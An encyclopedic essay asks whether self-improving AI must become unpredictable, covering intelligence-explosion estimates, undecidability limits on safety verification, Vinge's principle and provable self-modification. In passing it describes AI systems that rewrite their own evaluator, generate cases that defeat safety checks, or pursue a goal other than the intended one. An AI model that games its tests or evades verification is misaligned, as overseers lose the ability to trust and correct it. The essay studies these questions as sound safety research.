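# Whether self-improving AI systems must become unpredictable to humans

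## What the claim says, and what it means to predict a machine

Self-improvement, in artificial intelligence (AI), is any process in which a system helps produce a better version of itself or its output. The most common case is machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples. More ambitious cases include programs that search for better learning methods and software agents that rewrite their own code. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians and computer scientists have worried that such machines could advance beyond their builders' understanding. Some later researchers make the stronger claim that these machines must eventually become unpredictable to humans.

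### How a network gets its weights

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network receives an input, such as a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, as a list of numbers. It multiplies and adds these with its weights, layer after layer, to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. The weights start out random, so the first guesses are useless.

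Training improves a model's outputs by repeatedly adjusting its weights. The procedure compares an output with the right answer and computes the error, a single number that measures how wrong the output was. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. Finally, the procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next example.

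A network with a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input, can illustrate the arithmetic of training. Suppose the input 2 should give 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the error to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, a value nobody typed into the program.

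Anyone could have solved for the 3 in this example by hand. A large language model, a network trained to continue text, has billions of weights that training adjusts together, and few of them mean anything on their own. Engineers choose the network's structure, the data, the measure of error and the step size, but they can't write the weights themselves. Nobody knows, for example, how to write a rule about pixels that tells a cat from a dog, which is why people turned to training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has described AI as "grown more than designed".

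### From Turing's pupil to Good's explosion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He saw no contradiction in saying, in the same sentence, that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" and may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

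Ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a working example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Checkers programs scored each move by a list of factors their programmers had supplied, then reviewed the games they had played and changed how much each factor counted. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the people who wrote them. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that this could happen only after the machine had finished the job.

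The remaining part of the claim, a machine that designs machines, came from I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. His 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, printed in a volume dated 1966, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the abstract, Good expected his own theory of the brain to explain part of the first such machine's behaviour, but about its descendants he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" That question is about the machines' design principles, which is a separate matter from whether people could foresee what the machines would do. Good also left room for control. He wrote that the first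 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it in check.

### The argument, and where it can fail

Put together, these ideas give an argument that is still current:

1. Learning systems already improve themselves in ways their designers can neither foresee nor write down in advance.
2. They will come to do so faster, and over a wider range of abilities.
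3. So people will lose the ability to predict what they do.

The opening premise is true in a modest sense, since nobody foresees the weights. The argument can fail by inferring general improvement from narrow improvement, and by treating what is not foreseen in detail as unpredictable.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent recent case that self-improvement could be fast. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper considers what happens once AI systems do all the research. Better systems then amount to more research labour, but each further discovery is harder to make. The balance between these effects is captured by *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Central estimates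 from historical data on three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Many things might interfere, however. For example, nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion.

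All of that concerns speed in one field, AI research. The work is digital and has many clear measures of success, so a system can try a change and quickly see whether it helped. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback in biology may be slower, noisier and more expensive. They accept that AI systems could become superhuman at mathematics or computer security long before they are superhuman in general.

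The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman raises a more forceful objection about generality in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He argues that existing systems improve against objectives that people give them, and asks what the error measure for discovering algebra or calculus would have been. This seems right about existing systems, since nobody has demonstrated self-sustaining improvement of general ability. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because a network trained on measurable tasks might still invent a concept even if nobody can write an error measure for doing so. Klainerman also accepts that many of the mathematical results AI systems have recently produced are correct.

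Even if improvement does become fast and general, the conclusion doesn't follow without further argument. A casino can predict its yearly takings rather well without being able to predict a single spin of the wheel. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who has defended the unpredictability thesis at greatest length, allows for this kind of prediction. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unpredictability as an inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when its final goals are known, and adds that better-than-random statistical prediction is still possible. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) concludes that perfectly safe AI is out of reach but that safer AI is not, because people can make *some* predictions about the systems they design. His thesis is therefore much narrower than line 3 above, and the remaining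 dispute is about which predictions are still possible and whether they are the ones people need.

### Four levels of self-improvement

The word "self-improvement" covers very different things. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that terms like "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" lump together quite different ambitions. It helps to sort systems by what changes and what stays the same.

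In weight learning, a fixed procedure that people wrote adjusts a network's weights. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is an example. Turing had already addressed the apparent paradox of a machine whose rules change. He explained that learning changes only lesser rules, while the rule for changing them stays fixed.

In design search, people choose a space of possible designs and a score, and a program searches that space for better network layouts, optimizers (the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes) or algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an example. In a scheme that Yampolskiy proposed in 2015 and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up, searching for network layouts counts as "weak" recursive self-improvement because the surrounding framework never changes and the gains therefore diminish.

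An agent, in this sense, is a model running in a loop with tools and a memory. A self-modifying agent rewrites its own code, tools or instructions and keeps the versions that score better. The usual example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own software. Such systems are in one respect easier to follow than ordinary trained networks, because an engineer can read the software around a model, as Chen and colleagues note, but not a list of a billion weights.

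Recursive self-improvement is the case Good described, in which AI systems, with little human direction, design and build successors that are better at building further successors. Some papers use the term more broadly. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), it covers any system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications and uses the revised version from then on, which would already include the self-modifying agents. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also requires that a change the system keeps alter how it produces the next improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between applying a fixed recipe for updates and searching for a better recipe. This distinction is not sharp in practice, because edits that make a coding agent better at coding can also make it better at editing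 itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore partly meets the stricter definition, in one small domain. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) identifies no deployed system that has convincingly achieved full recursive self-improvement.

Every level needs an evaluator, the test or score that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. Chen and colleagues' survey mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded, though they could see only as much of the work inside AI companies as the companies publish. While the evaluator stays fixed and out of the system's reach, people can predict that each new version will do at least as well on that test as the version it replaced, but they know much less about whatever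 the test leaves out. Once a system can also rewrite the test, people can no longer predict that later versions will do at least as well on the original one.

### Four things one might predict

"Predictable" is just as vague. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One does worse on more winding roads, so a passenger can check the map before deciding whether to get in. Another is sensitive to fog. Two others fail in no simple pattern, so neither the map nor the weather helps the passenger. The average is known equally well for all six systems, but it is nearly useless to a passenger deciding whether to get in.

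Predicting a system's average performance is therefore different from predicting its ability at a given task. Its specific outputs and its behavior in new situations are two further things to predict. A chess program shows how much these four kinds of prediction can differ.

A chess program's average performance is easy to forecast, even for someone who barely knows how the pieces move. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, converts a rating gap of *d* points into an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. A program rated 400 points above its opponent should score about 91 points in 100 games.

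Predicting whether a program will win a particular endgame means judging its ability at a given task. This takes some knowledge of the program's strengths, which people can gain without following its play move by move. The checkers programs that Wiener described beat their programmers but were still clumsy at finishing a game, because they evaluated the board the same way from beginning to end. Anyone who knew this could predict roughly where they would play badly.

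For a game-playing program, the specific output is the next move. Some moves are easy to predict because they are the only legal ones, and a strong human player will guess many of the others. The guesses fail in the difficult positions, where the program plays better than people do. A second copy of the program would produce the same move if its choices involve no randomness, but using a copy is closer to running the machine than to predicting it.

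An ordinary chess program can only make legal moves, so the question of how it will behave in new situations hardly arises. A general-purpose agent playing the same match, with access to the computer running the game, might study the position, download a stronger chess program and copy its moves, or alter the file that records where the pieces stand. We can't predict which of these it will do from its chess rating.

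Moving from narrow to general systems adds power, but it also enlarges the one target of prediction for which chess programs offer almost nothing to predict. Evidence about the other three targets transfers poorly to this one. It is also not always sensible to try to predict the specific output. People ask a language model for a speech because they could not have written it themselves, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends forecasting whether the speech will be good and inoffensive rather than how it will be worded.

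### Unpredictable, unexplained, uncontrolled, misaligned

Discussions of AI risk often treat these four words as near synonyms. A prediction comes before the event, while an explanation accounts for what happened, usually afterwards. Turing's teacher can predict the pupil without being able to explain it. The reverse also happens. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He could read every line of it, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The program did not learn or improve, yet it was still opaque to an observer, so that kind of opacity is not a sign of intelligence. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) also has separate entries for unpredictability and unexplainability, where unexplainability means that no explanation can be both fully accurate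 and comprehensible.

Control is the ability to stop a system, overrule its decisions and correct it, which is different from being able to predict it. Astronomers can predict a comet's path but cannot change it, and the owner of a chess program can switch it off without being able to predict its moves. Prediction helps with control because a person has to know when to intervene, but other abilities help too. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count understanding, evaluating, monitoring, constraining and interrupting as parts of the same capacity, so one might, within limits, make up for a loss in another. They also caution that a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control does not by itself show that control has become inadequate.

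Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its designers or users intended, which is different from being unpredictable. A chess program that wins with moves its owner would never have found is unpredictable but still aligned. Wiener gave the opposite case of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which keeps making bottles, as anyone who read the program would expect, until unsellable bottles bankrupt the owner.

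## Whether a less capable mind can predict a more capable one

Some arguments that advanced AI will be unpredictable do not depend on how it is built. The oldest come from the theory of computation and apply to simple programs as much as to intelligent ones. In others, the premises concern intelligence itself, and the conclusion is that a less capable mind cannot predict what a more capable one will do.

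### Why no single test works for every program

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always finish and give the right answer for every program and input.

Suppose a program D could always determine correctly whether any given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of another program and uses D to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If D outputs "stops", G goes into an endless loop, and if D outputs "never stops", G stops at once. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever D predicts, so D can't be right every time.

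Pérez-Acle (2026) stresses in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that the result is lopsided. Running a program can confirm that it stops, but never that it will run forever. One of his examples is a short program, with no intelligence, that goes through the even numbers looking for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since the eighteenth century. Pérez-Acle ran it on every even number up to 2,000,004 and it never performed the action, but that does not prove that it won't at the next one.

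In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about stopping to almost every other fact about a program's behaviour. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) states his theorem for any class of programs that depends only on what the programs compute, so that two programs with the same outputs for the same inputs are either both in the class or both outside it. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it belongs to such a class, unless the class is empty or contains every program.

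The usual proof of Rice's theorem, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, turns any such test into a test for halting. For example, a test that could determine whether any program adds two numbers correctly could also determine whether a program M stops on an input *w*. The proof builds a new program that first runs M on *w* and, if M stops, adds two numbers supplied by the user. The new program adds correctly if M stops on *w* and otherwise never gives an answer, so testing it for addition would reveal whether M stops. No test can do that for every M and *w*, so the test for addition can't exist. Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, and these are often easy to check.

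Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input is safe for people. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that is otherwise pessimistic about prediction, point out that this settles little. Much the same reasoning shows that no method can recognise every program that behaves like a calculator, yet reliable calculators exist. Their engineers wrote a program simple enough to reason about, rather than picking an arbitrary one and looking for a way to test it. The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they allow proofs about a particular program and methods that work for a restricted class.

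One such method is the eBPF verifier, which guards the core of the Linux operating system and admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe. Another is proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that a simple checker can verify. Both reject some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules *n* bits long must fail to accept some harmless program of about the same length. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about individual cases, that a fixed verifier can't certify those above some level of complexity even when they comply. These limits are acceptable when the gatekeeper is free to refuse. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accordingly recommend building AI architectures that guarantee the wanted property,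 including that the system always halts, rather than checking an arbitrary model afterwards. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes even the general impossibility, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general apply to traits such as being contained or moral.

Whether present AI systems belong to a manageable class depends on what counts as part of the system. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word or word fragment it produces, so that step always ends. Franco and Gershenson show that a model turned into an agent with tools is subject to the halting problem if it can run any program. Real agents have limited time and memory, which makes their safety decidable, provided a computer can check whether something meets the definition of danger. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest that a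 computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems.

All of this describes the worst case. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% of those he could classify ever performed the forbidden action, and watching each for 128 steps was enough to catch every one that did. Hard cases seem to be rare unless somebody constructs them. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because a capable system under pressure to pass a check could produce hard cases much more often than a random-number generator does.

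The theorems also apply equally to every algorithm, which makes them a poor fit for the question of whether a weaker mind can predict a stronger one. A superintelligence could not solve the halting problem either, nor could it correctly predict a program written to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. Undecidability therefore gives no reason to think that machines become less predictable as they become more capable, beyond the low threshold at which they can run arbitrary programs.

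### Processes without a shortcut

If someone turns over a coin once a minute, starting from heads, we can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without following each turn. Other processes seem to offer no such shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls them computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step. Yampolskiy cites this idea alongside Rice's theorem in *Unpredictability of AI*.

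Pérez-Acle proves a precise, related result. Running a program for *T* steps always reveals whether it will do the forbidden thing within that time. But any checker that is right about every program must spend roughly *T* steps on some of them. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which it has time to do only if the checker finishes early. Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full period was right every time. The other seven, one that ran it for half the period and six that used other shortcuts, were wrong every time.

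If engineers can learn what a program does only by running it, they can still run it in a sealed environment before they release it. Such a test is incomplete for an agent, because an agent's actions depend on replies from people, websites and other programs, and a sealed environment can only imitate those replies.

A system that is irreducible in detail can still behave regularly on a larger scale. Yampolskiy himself reports work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule about their neighbours. They found that some irreducible systems become predictable when described coarsely, without tracking individual cells. Weather forecasters similarly predict storms without tracking air molecules. This approach would help with AI only if the coarse description included the things people care about.

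Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply a version of the no-shortcut idea to thinking. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will conclude before it has weighed the reasons. If people had a fairly simple procedure for predicting whether the system's conclusions would lead to harm, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and know the result without deliberating. That would contradict the assumption, so they conclude that no such procedure exists.

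The argument depends largely on the words "simple" and "certain". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain might predict what he will choose for dinner, because the outsider's calculation would be larger than the deliberation. Safety engineers can likewise use more computing power than the system they are studying uses. People also know some of their own conclusions in advance. Someone wondering how to pay the rent can be almost sure, without weighing the option, that he won't decide to rob a bank.

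### Vinge's principle

After publishing a story about an animal with amplified intelligence, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge tried to write a sequel about the first amplified human. The editor John Campbell rejected one attempt with the words, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of the rejection and his conclusion that extrapolation breaks down when writers try to imagine intelligences greater than their own.

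Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the idea more exactly, saying that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have foreseen its moves.

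Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which the definition rules out.

The proof works if predicting the decisions means predicting all of them, so a single wrong prediction is enough to make its conclusion true. Someone might correctly guess 38 of a chess program's 40 moves and lose the game because of the other two. The proof is equally compatible with that result and with guessing none of the moves. Yampolskiy suggests, as a heuristic, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence, but this doesn't follow from the proof.

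The argument also assumes that the predictor has no help and limited time. Arbital's entry includes the condition "without machine aid", and a reader explains in a comment below it that a person could in principle do all of Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper and so get every move. The reader concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. A second computer could do the calculations as quickly as Deep Blue did. The person would then have an exact prediction without being any better at chess in the ordinary sense, so the step from "can produce the same decisions" to "is as smart" holds only for unaided minds.

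Finally, a more capable program can surprise people only if there is room to play better than they do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a human who knows the game, and its play will not surprise them. The same entry describes a program that is less competent than people overall but may still surprise them with its strategies, because it searches a part of the problem that they handle badly.

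Even where all these conditions hold, the principle applies only to specific outputs. People can still measure a system's average performance and find out which tasks it can do. They can also sometimes predict that a system will not take a certain kind of action in a new situation, without knowing which action it will take. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not foresee its moves but could be confident that they would all be legal.

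### Whether prediction gets steadily harder

Yampolskiy compares people with a machine that is already smarter than all of them. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to show that the difficulty of prediction grows gradually, using terms from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The total reward it will collect is called the return. The agent can't see the future, so it estimates the return it can expect from a given situation, and this estimate is called the value. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions in each situation.

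In a simple environment, an agent's policy can be a list of what to do in each situation. In a complex one, the essay argues, the agent needs a model that predicts how its surroundings will change and what its own actions will cause. The policy follows from the agent's current state, its model and its value estimates, so an observer must account for all three to predict its next action. More intelligent agents have better models, so the observer has more to capture. An observer with a worse model would have to reproduce a better one accurately, which the essay treats as a contradiction.

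The essay argues that a more intelligent agent will probably also be faster and more efficient than a less intelligent observer, because complex environments favour speed and efficiency as well as accuracy. It makes this argument in reply to the objection that the observer might make up for a poorer model by being faster or more efficient. The essay adds that artificial networks already work much faster than people do.

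The problem with the argument is that a better model is also closer to the truth, which the observer may know. A child learning multiplication can give almost any answer to 7 × 8, while a calculator gives 56. The child is harder to predict because she is worse at multiplication. With most skills, an agent probably becomes easier to predict as it catches up with the observer, because its mistakes disappear. Further improvement makes its specific choices harder to foresee only after it has overtaken the observer. The essay makes a related point, that on easy problems an agent's value estimates approach the correct ones.

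An accurate model of the world is different from an accurate model of the agent. A dog knows far less about the world than its owner does, but it can still predict a walk from the sound of the lead coming off the hook.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

The best-known reply to Vinge's principle comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. Similarly, he expects Kasparov to beat an ordinary grandmaster, so he can predict a good deal about the final position without knowing which moves will lead to it.

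Under the Elo formula, each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio of the stronger side's expected points to the weaker side's by ten. The stronger side's expected score per game is about 0.91 with a lead of 400 and about 0.99 with a lead of 800. Its results also become easier to predict as it improves, even though its moves become harder to guess. Leaving draws aside, one side's score over 100 games between equals will typically be within about 5 points of the expected 50. The typical error falls to about 3 points with a lead of 400 and about 1 with a lead of 800. The forecaster needs only the two ratings and some arithmetic, so a poor chess player can make this prediction about two programs that would both easily beat any human.

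In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Professionals would hardly have considered the program's move 37 in the second game, and some commentators at first took it for a mistake. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. The win did not surprise anyone who had followed the first game, even though the move was close to unpredictable.

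Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities a spectator would have given to Deep Blue's moves. The spectator therefore has the same expectations about each program's next move. But an odd move from RandomBlue should make her expect it to lose sooner, while an odd move from Deep Blue should make her expect it to do better than she had thought, because the move probably has a strength she missed. Her expectations about the result depend on her belief that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it, which her probabilities for the separate moves do not include.

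Yudkowsky says we can predict Kasparov's results because we know his goal on the chessboard. Likewise, to predict that he will reach the airport, a passenger must know that the friend driving him wants to get him to his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. AlphaGo's case was easy in this respect because people wrote the rules and defined winning, and the program could only place stones.

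Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can have comparable knowledge about an advanced AI system. They argue that if the system's goal is just a summary of its behaviour, using the goal to predict that behaviour is circular. If training produced the goal, it may differ from the one the trainers intended. A robot that learned to find the red square in a maze might start painting the floor red once it had access to paint. Writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this a technological fantasy because the most capable systems get their behaviour from training.

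The charge of circularity goes too far. A friend's past conduct is good evidence about where he will drive today, even if his "goals" are only a summary of that conduct. But such evidence can't guarantee that the pattern will continue in circumstances unlike any in which people have observed him. The worry about training is harder to answer, and experiments have produced small systems that keep a skill in a new setting while pursuing the wrong aim. An error about the goal also becomes more serious as the system becomes more capable, just as a skilled driver who is secretly heading for the coast will get there more reliably than a poor one. The essay on increasing difficulty makes the same point about agents that maximise an imperfect substitute for what people want. The more strongly they optimise, the more likely they are to do damage, so people need to know the goal more precisely.

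A chess player cares only about the result, but in most of life it also matters how the result is reached. A passenger, for example, cares whether the car stays off the pavement on the way to the destination. Yampolskiy raises a version of this objection, writing that a desirable state of the world can be reached by infinitely many paths, most of them harmful. To be useful for safety, a forecast has to cover what happens on the way as well as the outcome.

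Some predictions don't require much knowledge of a system's goal. Energy and materials are useful for almost any purpose, so an observer can expect a capable system to acquire them. Arbital's example is an alien machine with superconducting cables, which people could recognise as a way of moving electrical power without knowing what the power was for. Known natural laws also rule out some outcomes. However clever a system is, it should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, considers it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, and recommends beginning with what physics rules out. Such predictions are reliable but rather general. The expectation that a system will seek resources is a reason for concern, but it isn't enough to predict what the system will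 do on a particular day.

### Whether human understanding has a ceiling

All of these replies take it for granted that people can at least describe what they are trying to predict. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, questions that. In October 2026 he joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which AI developers could reasonably start recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels:

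1. A "supercharged" version of present AI proves theorems and breaks into computers far more easily, but mostly stays in the digital world.
2. AI acts on the physical world by itself, for example by running robot factories, and still reasons in terms that people can follow.
3. AI conceives of the world so differently that people can't grasp what it is doing, even if it tries to consult them.

Conitzer compares the last of these to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can express a view about having dinner before going to the park, but it can't consider the question about countries, and even after the move it will understand very little of what happened. If AI reached that level, knowing its goal would be of limited help, because people might not have the concepts to state it. Conitzer doesn't claim that this will happen. He says he isn't sure how anyone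 would argue that self-improvement would stop short of it, or who has thought much about the question.

Some people think the dog comparison fails because humans, however slow, could understand anything given enough time. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considered the related question of whether a mind above some level of learning ability can keep improving without limit, and whether humans have reached that level. One reason he gave for doubt is that every other animal we know of has a clear ceiling. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Humans also learn in programmed phases, and many of us reach a limit in mathematics or music. Any mind that learns quickly does so by favouring some kinds of explanation over others, which should limit what it can learn.

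Hall supported universality by observing that people can't visualise four-dimensional objects but have learned to calculate with them and predict their properties. The argument he found most compelling was that, although a single scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, the scientific community has repeatedly replaced its basic ideas, including some that evolution built into us, and shows no sign of an upper bound. Even so, he suspected that the average individual might fall just below the universal level.

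Conitzer is less sure. Physicists can predict the results of quantum experiments very well, but he suspects that understanding quantum physics intuitively may already be at the limit of human ability. He imagines an alien that has the same difficulty with ordinary mechanics. It could calculate the outcome of any experiment with balls and ramps described to it, but might never think of the wheel, because it wouldn't know which questions to ask.

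Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of a person in the eleventh century who sees the blueprint of a modern air conditioner and does not recognise it as a solution to anything. A defender of universality can accept this example, because the eleventh-century reader only lacked some physics, which his descendants learned with brains much like his. But learning it took them centuries, and that delay makes the dispute over universality matter less for prediction than it seems to. Hall calculated that, if computing costs kept falling as they had, then ten years after the first human-level AI the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person thinks, reading an average book with full comprehension in one second. Even if people could eventually understand everything such a system did, they might not understand it in time to predict it.

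## What self-modification and speed add to the argument

An observer who has learned to predict a system can rely on that knowledge only while the system stays much the same. Ordinary training already makes that knowledge less reliable, because each weight update changes the system a little. A self-modifying system can also change the procedure that updates its weights, so how it learned in the past may be a poor guide to how it will learn next.

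### Changing the rule that makes the changes

In the network with a single weight *w*, training moved *w* from 1 towards 3. With a step size of 0.05, each step removes 40% of the remaining distance, so anyone can predict where *w* will end up. That prediction relies on the step size staying at 0.05, and it may no longer hold if the program can rewrite its own step size. If the program changes the step size to 0.25, *w* alternates between 1 and 5 forever. If it changes the step size to 0.3, *w* goes from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, and swings further from 3 with every step.

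Limiting the step size would make the result predictable again, even if we didn't know which sizes the program would choose. If it can choose only sizes between 0.01 and 0.24, every step removes at least 8% of the remaining distance to 3.

Self-modification adds no new unpredictability in principle. A programmer can always replace a self-modifying program with a fixed one that stores the changing code as data and interprets it, so the theorems about halting apply equally to both. Self-modification does make prediction harder in practice, because the more parts of itself a system can change, the fewer a forecaster can assume will stay the same, unless something limits the changes.

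### A machine that proves each change before making it

The strictest limit anyone has proposed comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. It works as follows:

1. The designers give the machine a program for acting in its surroundings, a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes), and axioms describing its hardware, its own code and whatever they know about its surroundings.
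2. While the program acts, another part of the machine, the proof searcher, works systematically through the proofs that follow from the axioms.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to some particular new code now has a higher expected utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
4. If it finds one, the machine makes the switch. The new code can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

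The comparison includes the option of searching for longer, so a proof also shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that the machine therefore needs no separate mechanism for improving how it improves itself, because the same test applies at every level.

Nobody can foresee the machine's final code, but its designers know before they switch it on that every rewrite will raise expected utility, just as we know that *w* will approach 3.

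This guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function. If an axiom about the surroundings is false, the machine can make a harmful change even with a valid proof. It may also discard anything the utility function leaves out, such as code that people can read, in its first rewrite. Designers who want to keep some other property, such as never sending data over a network, could require proof that each rewrite preserves it, but the machine may then hardly ever change. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement, so the machine will pass over some good rewrites because it can't prove they are good.

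### Why a prover can't fully trust its successor

Such a machine has particular trouble approving a new version of itself that will make its own decisions by proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes these as agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. The original agent needs a reason to trust that its distant descendants will keep its goals.

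Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is designing a child agent that will follow the same rule. The child will face situations that the parent can't foresee, so the parent can't check the child's actions one at a time. It needs a general assurance that any action T proves safe really is safe. This seems a modest requirement, since the parent already relies on T for its own actions.

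The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why the parent can't have it. According to his theorem, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can already prove P. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself and means "if T proves S, then P". It runs like this:

1. Suppose T proves S. T can verify that proof, so it also proves "T proves S". Putting this together with S, it proves P.
2. By the assurance "if T proves P, then P", P is true. So if T proves S, then P is true.
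3. But that is exactly what S states, so T has now proved S.
4. T can verify this too, and P follows.

The argument works for any statement P. If T could prove the assurance for every statement, it could also prove that 1 equals 0 and that every action is safe. A consistent T therefore can't be used to approve the child in this way. A strong enough T can be used to approve a child with weaker axioms, but that child could only approve a grandchild with even weaker axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

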